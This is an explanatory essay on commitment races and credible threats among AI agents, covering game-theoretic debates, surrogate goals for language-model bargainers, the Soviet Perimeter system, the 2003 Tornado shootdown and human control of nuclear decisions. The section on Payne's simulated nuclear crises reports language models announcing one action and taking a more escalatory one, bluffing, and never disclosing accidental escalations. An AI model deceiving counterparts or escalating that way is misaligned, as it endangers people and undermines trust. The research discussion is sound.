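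### Commitment races

Each side therefore wants the other to learn of its commitment before making one of its own. If both commit at the same time, they get −100 and −10, the worst result for each. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AI systems could end up in this situation because they benefit from committing early, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. An agent that can predict another's commitment may give way before the other has made it, so by "early" he does not mean early in clock time.

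Even defensive commitments can lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. If they must divide 100, and one considers 60 its fair share while the other considers 50 its own, each sees the other's demand as bullying and neither can back down.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why such conflicts might be worse among AI systems than among people. Changing a program's code can produce a lifelong commitment that few people could keep, and other agents may find that commitment easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or care little about their reputation. He presents these claims as tentative and does not say that disaster is the default outcome.

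Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that only foolish agents would reward whoever commits first. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless it gets $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so the greedy player gains nothing by making it. In the extortion example, the threatener gains 30 when the victim pays and loses 10 when it refuses, so it loses on average if the victim pays less than a quarter of the time. But this deters only a threatener that takes the victim's policy into account. If the threatener has already bound itself to carry out the threat, the victim loses 100 each time it refuses.

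Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he was not confident that developers would build such agents. An AI system could learn from textbook game theory, or from people, to give in to anyone who has credibly committed. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overstated. An agent that is unsure about its opponent may see conflict as a gamble worth taking, even if both regret it afterwards. Agents may also fail to agree on which demands are fair. Conditional commitments help them allow for more contingencies, but each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decision depends on the other's.

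*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes a more detailed proposal for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that such an agent has no real need to hurry. The agent can avoid looking at what the other has done, think for as long as it likes, and then commit to a moderate demand with graded penalties. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty reduces the other agent's share, which increases the penalty in return, until both are left with 47%. The 2-point overlap in their demands leads them to destroy 6% of the pie, but does not start a war.

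Three days after expressing 75% confidence in this solution, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and give way to any opponent that had committed rigidly without knowing about the exception. This would spare the agent a damaging clash and would not seem to invite exploitation. But if agents reason this way, rigid commitments become advantageous again and the race can return. The author still thinks graded penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but this benefit is more modest and depends on the agents' demands already being close.

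### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle threats when neither side can bind itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

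On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and privately chose an action. The 30 possible actions formed a scale from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and territory generally shifted towards the side that had escalated further. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them higher up the scale, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

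Payne counted an action as matching its announcement if the two were close together on a numerical scale that the models could not see.

| Model | Matched its announcement | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's actions matched its announcements less often as the stakes rose, a change that its average does not show. They matched 84% of the time at the lower levels of escalation, but in the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, Claude went further than announced 70% of the time.

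Threats rarely worked. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to follow through. Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably, but the two models' success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%. Nuclear-level actions worked no better than explicit threats, with opponents de-escalating after 25% of 268 actions. For nuclear weapons use, Payne's main text gives a success rate of 18%, but the appendix counts 4 successes in 28 cases, or 14%.

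These rates do not show that threats made opponents more stubborn, because that would require a comparison with similar turns without threats. They also provide little evidence about commitment devices, since the models could rely only on words and reputation. Most of these threats were closer to the empty threat in the earlier example than to the automatic device.

Payne concludes that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, yet they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility against itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. When Gemini played itself, both sides had low credibility, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 1. The three games also used different scenarios. Payne's conclusion therefore rests largely on one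 game, although the contrast between the Claude and GPT-5.2 games suggests that what each side is credible about matters. Opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, then won six of eight games with deadlines, some by escalating suddenly after a long period of caution.

The accidents show Schelling's problem of unintended harm more clearly. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action, which an accident then raised to full strategic nuclear war, the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose strategic war once.

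The design pushed the models towards escalation by rewarding the side that went further and, in several scenarios, warning that backing down would bring ruin. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly, and the developers have since released newer models. The experiment is evidence that these models could bluff and escalate in such a setting, but it is weaker evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real crisis.

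### Surrogate goals

When a victim refuses to pay, the threatener ends up worse off, which gives it a reason to commit first. A surrogate goal avoids this by changing what the threatener threatens. The principal gives its agent a second goal, such as preventing the threatener from burning its own money, and makes the agent care about this as much as the real harm. In the example, the threatener can now threaten to burn 10 of its own money instead of spending 10 to cause harm worth 100. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the threatener still loses 10, but the principal loses nothing.

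Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, and the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal. The threatener gains 22 on average in both cases. With a surrogate goal, the principal's average loss falls from 44 to 24, because the principal still pays 30 in 80% of cases but no longer suffers the harm when the agent refuses. The surrogate goal makes failed extortion much less destructive without reducing the threatener's average gain, but it does not stop extortion.

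*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tests whether language models can behave this way. Each of its 101 scenarios has an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost as much to carry out. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours if the owner refuses. In the other, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. A successful method should make the model give in to the money-burning threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one.

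The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the decision never saw the original threat.
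- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, with the three-step procedure just behind and the simple prompt far worse. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested for side effects in 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the models should have behaved as before. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices least, by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they did not. It also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step procedure.

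Oesterheld and colleagues used old models, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and running other tests on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models initially never gave in to threats, so the researchers wrote prompts that made them give in more often. The agents could only give in or refuse. If an agent could also answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money should be.

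The experiment also leaves out the threatener, which has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. It has reason to doubt this, because the principal would be better off if its agent only pretended to care and then refused to pay to save someone else's money. A threatener that suspects this will go back to threatening the real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, so that the threatener does better by targeting the surrogate goal. But if the threatener ignores that goal or doubts that the agent cares about it, the agent will refuse more ordinary threats and the principal may suffer the full loss of 100 more often.

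## Commitments that cannot be reversed, and the role of human control

A commitment that works by removing choices also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Hammond and colleagues discuss this danger under the heading "Rigidity and Mistaken Commitments". Even when a threat is meant to deter something harmful, entrusting it to an AI agent takes people out of the decision, so a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system could lead to an attack that nobody could stop. Irresponsible actors might also commit to punishments far out of proportion to the offence. A person could back down from such a threat and lose face, but a device would carry it out as designed. Yet other parties may believe the threat only because no human can intervene, so anyone who wants to make a credible threat has a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

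The danger grows when several parties have bound themselves. Their commitments may be incompatible, as in a commitment race, and Hammond and colleagues add that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. For the latter claim they cite *Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010), which studies elections where people vote one after another, each knowing the earlier votes and the later voters' preferences. For many voting rules, strategic voting can elect a candidate whom almost every voter ranks last or second to last. Such cases are not typical. In simulations of two common rules, more voters on average preferred the strategic result to the honest one than the reverse. The paper supports the idea that a series of sensible but irreversible choices may end badly for nearly everyone, but it is not evidence about cascades.

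A cascade is easy to construct, however. Suppose ten lenders have each programmed their software to leave a market if any other lender leaves, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaving by mistake. The chance that all ten leave is then about 9.6% a year.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Hammond and colleagues' main example is Perimeter, which the Soviet military built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. They describe it as automatic and largely irrevocable, though histories of the system are less clear about whether it was automatic.

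*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) revealed the system to the public. In Blair's account, the general staff activates it in a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. If the station's sensors detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communication with the general staff, the station transmits a launch order. Special rockets then fly over the missile fields and relay the order to the missiles, which fire without help from local crews. A small team at the station carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is automatic.

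Soviet insiders disagreed about whether anyone at that stage could choose not to launch. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records two accounts. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that nobody needed to push a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had designed an automatic trigger with his subordinates, said that the head of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized". Colonel Valery Yarynich perfected Perimeter, the system that went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman, who knew him, wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that it was partially automatic and that a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker might have to decide whether to launch.

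The evidence favours the view that a human would have made the final decision. Surikov had no obvious reason to deny that the military had built his own design. Blair's article is also weaker evidence for full automation than it seems, because Yarynich was one of his sources and the "mechanical procedures" may refer to the same officers' work. Blair and Korobushin agree that someone had to switch the system on beforehand. Perimeter therefore seems to have moved the decision from leaders who might be dead to junior officers who would be alive but cut off. It is not known how free those officers would have felt to refuse.

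The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which was a more basic defect in a deterrent. In the terms used here, the secrecy made it a commitment without credibility. Yarynich told Hoffman that this was utter stupidity, since such a system deters only an adversary that knows about it.

In an interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson offers another explanation of Perimeter's purpose. Soviet leaders who saw an attack on their radar might have had ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. If they knew retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the alarm was real. Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer overall. Korobushin's interview gives some reason to doubt this, because he said Soviet planners had prepared to launch while American missiles were still in the air. Perimeter could also falsely indicate an attack, which a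 report by the think tank RAND treats as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

### The British aircraft shot down in 2003

In the other case, from the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the official inquiry, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's system classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the crew. The crew queried the Tornado's identification system, received no reply and launched the missile themselves in self-defence. Hammond and colleagues write instead that an automated system shot down the plane, and that its operators had one minute to override it but decided to trust its judgement.

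The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, not because the weapon chose its own targets. The crew could therefore reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

None of this involved a commitment, because nobody had promised or threatened to fire in order to influence Iraq, and the crew were free to hold back. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Excessive trust in automation is a better description, since Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but it is only part of the explanation. The board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including a fault in the Tornado's identification system, missing codes in the battery's identification system,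 and classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Human control achieved little because most of what the crew knew came from the machine they were supposed to check.

### The trade-off between credibility and control

Suppose, as in the earlier extortion example, that a threat works only if the harm follows a refusal more than 30% of the time. A device triggers the harm, but a human can veto it. If the human cannot tell real triggers from false ones, the veto stops both equally often, so the human must let more than 30% of all triggers through for the threat to work. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the risk of carrying out the threat by accident is then more than 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3% a year. Over 30 years the risk is at least 8.6%, compared with 26% without a veto. Vetoing more often would lower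 the risk further, but the threat would stop working.

The conflict disappears if the human can recognise false alarms and stops only those. The threat is then carried out after every real trigger, so it is as credible as a fully automatic one, and no false alarm causes harm. Partial accuracy also helps. If the human stops 90% of false alarms and 20% of real triggers, the threat still has an 80% chance of being carried out after a real trigger, and the risk of an accident falls to 0.1% a year.

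People have sometimes caught a machine's error before acting on it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike on 26 September 1983. Petrov judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command.

Even a human who can accurately tell real triggers from false alarms may weaken the threat. If free to consider the consequences, that person may veto retaliation after a real trigger, because carrying out a threat that has already failed usually gains the threatener nothing. To preserve the threat, the human would have to judge only whether the alarm was genuine and ignore whether retaliation was wise. This would be hard for anyone in a nuclear crisis, and the other side would have to believe that the person would do it.

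### Whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible

The incentive to remove humans depends on whether people find automatic threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments, with 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024 and 117 British members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin first vaguely warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In a second version, he explicitly threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some participants read that humans would still control the launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. The MPs read both versions in random order.

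In the first experiment, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when it was under human control, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% when it was under human control. This experiment stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment left out that statement. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

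The MPs reacted differently, as the table of their average answers shows.

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Putin (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, whether deliberate or accidental, but it made them about 9 points less likely to support defying the threat. These results fit poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but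 the experiment tested neither.

The scenario also favoured automation because participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the launch system was switched on. The target of a real threat might have no such confirmation, as the history of Perimeter shows. Together, the results suggest that a government could gain something by automating its nuclear threats, but much less than the comparison with a doomsday machine implies.

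### Keeping humans in the loop

Hammond and colleagues propose restricting where AI agents may make commitments and of what kinds, and ensuring that nobody can remove humans completely from high-stakes decisions. Some governments have taken steps towards this for nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command, but do not list Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

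A broader understanding followed in 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026: *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

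Either government could break an understanding this vague with few consequences, and a requirement that humans be "involved" is easy to meet. Humans were involved when the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado, and Perimeter needed people to switch it on. Even a stricter rule would be hard to verify, because a software change could remove the human step without any outward sign. The understanding may still have some value, since both governments have their own reasons to fear a machine that starts a war by mistake, and non-binding statements can work when interests coincide.

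Hammond and colleagues caution that a human in the loop does not guarantee control. People tend to defer to automated systems (automation bias), and they have other weaknesses that AI might help to correct. A useful rule would therefore have to specify what the person knows independently of the machine, how long the person has to decide, and whether refusing is a real option. The British recommendations after the 2003 shootdown mostly concerned information. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure.

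### Limiting the power to commit

The other remedy is to make commitments less rigid. Hammond and colleagues call for research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly and openly when circumstances change. Renegotiation requires the consent of every party, while an escape clause lets one party leave on terms fixed in advance.

In the earlier data sale, the buyer has paid 10 for data worth 16, and the seller expects delivery to cost 6. If a fault raises that cost to 20 and an enforcer still requires delivery, the buyer gains 6 and the seller loses 10. If the seller instead pays the buyer 18 to cancel, the buyer gains 8 and the seller loses 8, so both are better off.

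An escape clause would let the seller cancel without asking by paying the buyer a fee. A fee of 5 would make the commitment worthless, because delivery costs 6 even when nothing goes wrong, so the seller would always cancel. A fee of 7 would hold the seller to the deal in normal conditions, but the seller would still cancel if the cost rose to 12, even though the data would be worth more than that to the buyer. A fee of 16 works best because it leaves the buyer as well off as delivery would, and the seller cancels only when delivery would cost more than the data is worth. Alternatively, the clause could allow a lower fee only after a specified event, such as a server failure, but then someone would have to verify that the event occurred.

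Renegotiation does less to prevent extortion. A victim who has refused to pay 30 might still pay 20 to stop a device that would inflict harm worth 100. The payment avoids the harm, but the threatener profits.

A limit on the size of penalties could be more selective. A penalty makes a threat credible only if it exceeds what the threatener would lose by carrying the threat out, which was 10 in the extortion example. The seller's promise needs a penalty of just over 6, so a limit of 8 would allow the promise while preventing the threat from being credible. It would also rule out threats of mutual disaster, which need far larger penalties because the threatener would lose so much by carrying them out. It would not stop threats that the threatener would lose little by carrying out. A blackmailer who would lose only 1 by publishing stolen files needs a penalty of barely more than 1, so a limit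 low enough to stop the blackmail would also prevent the data sale.
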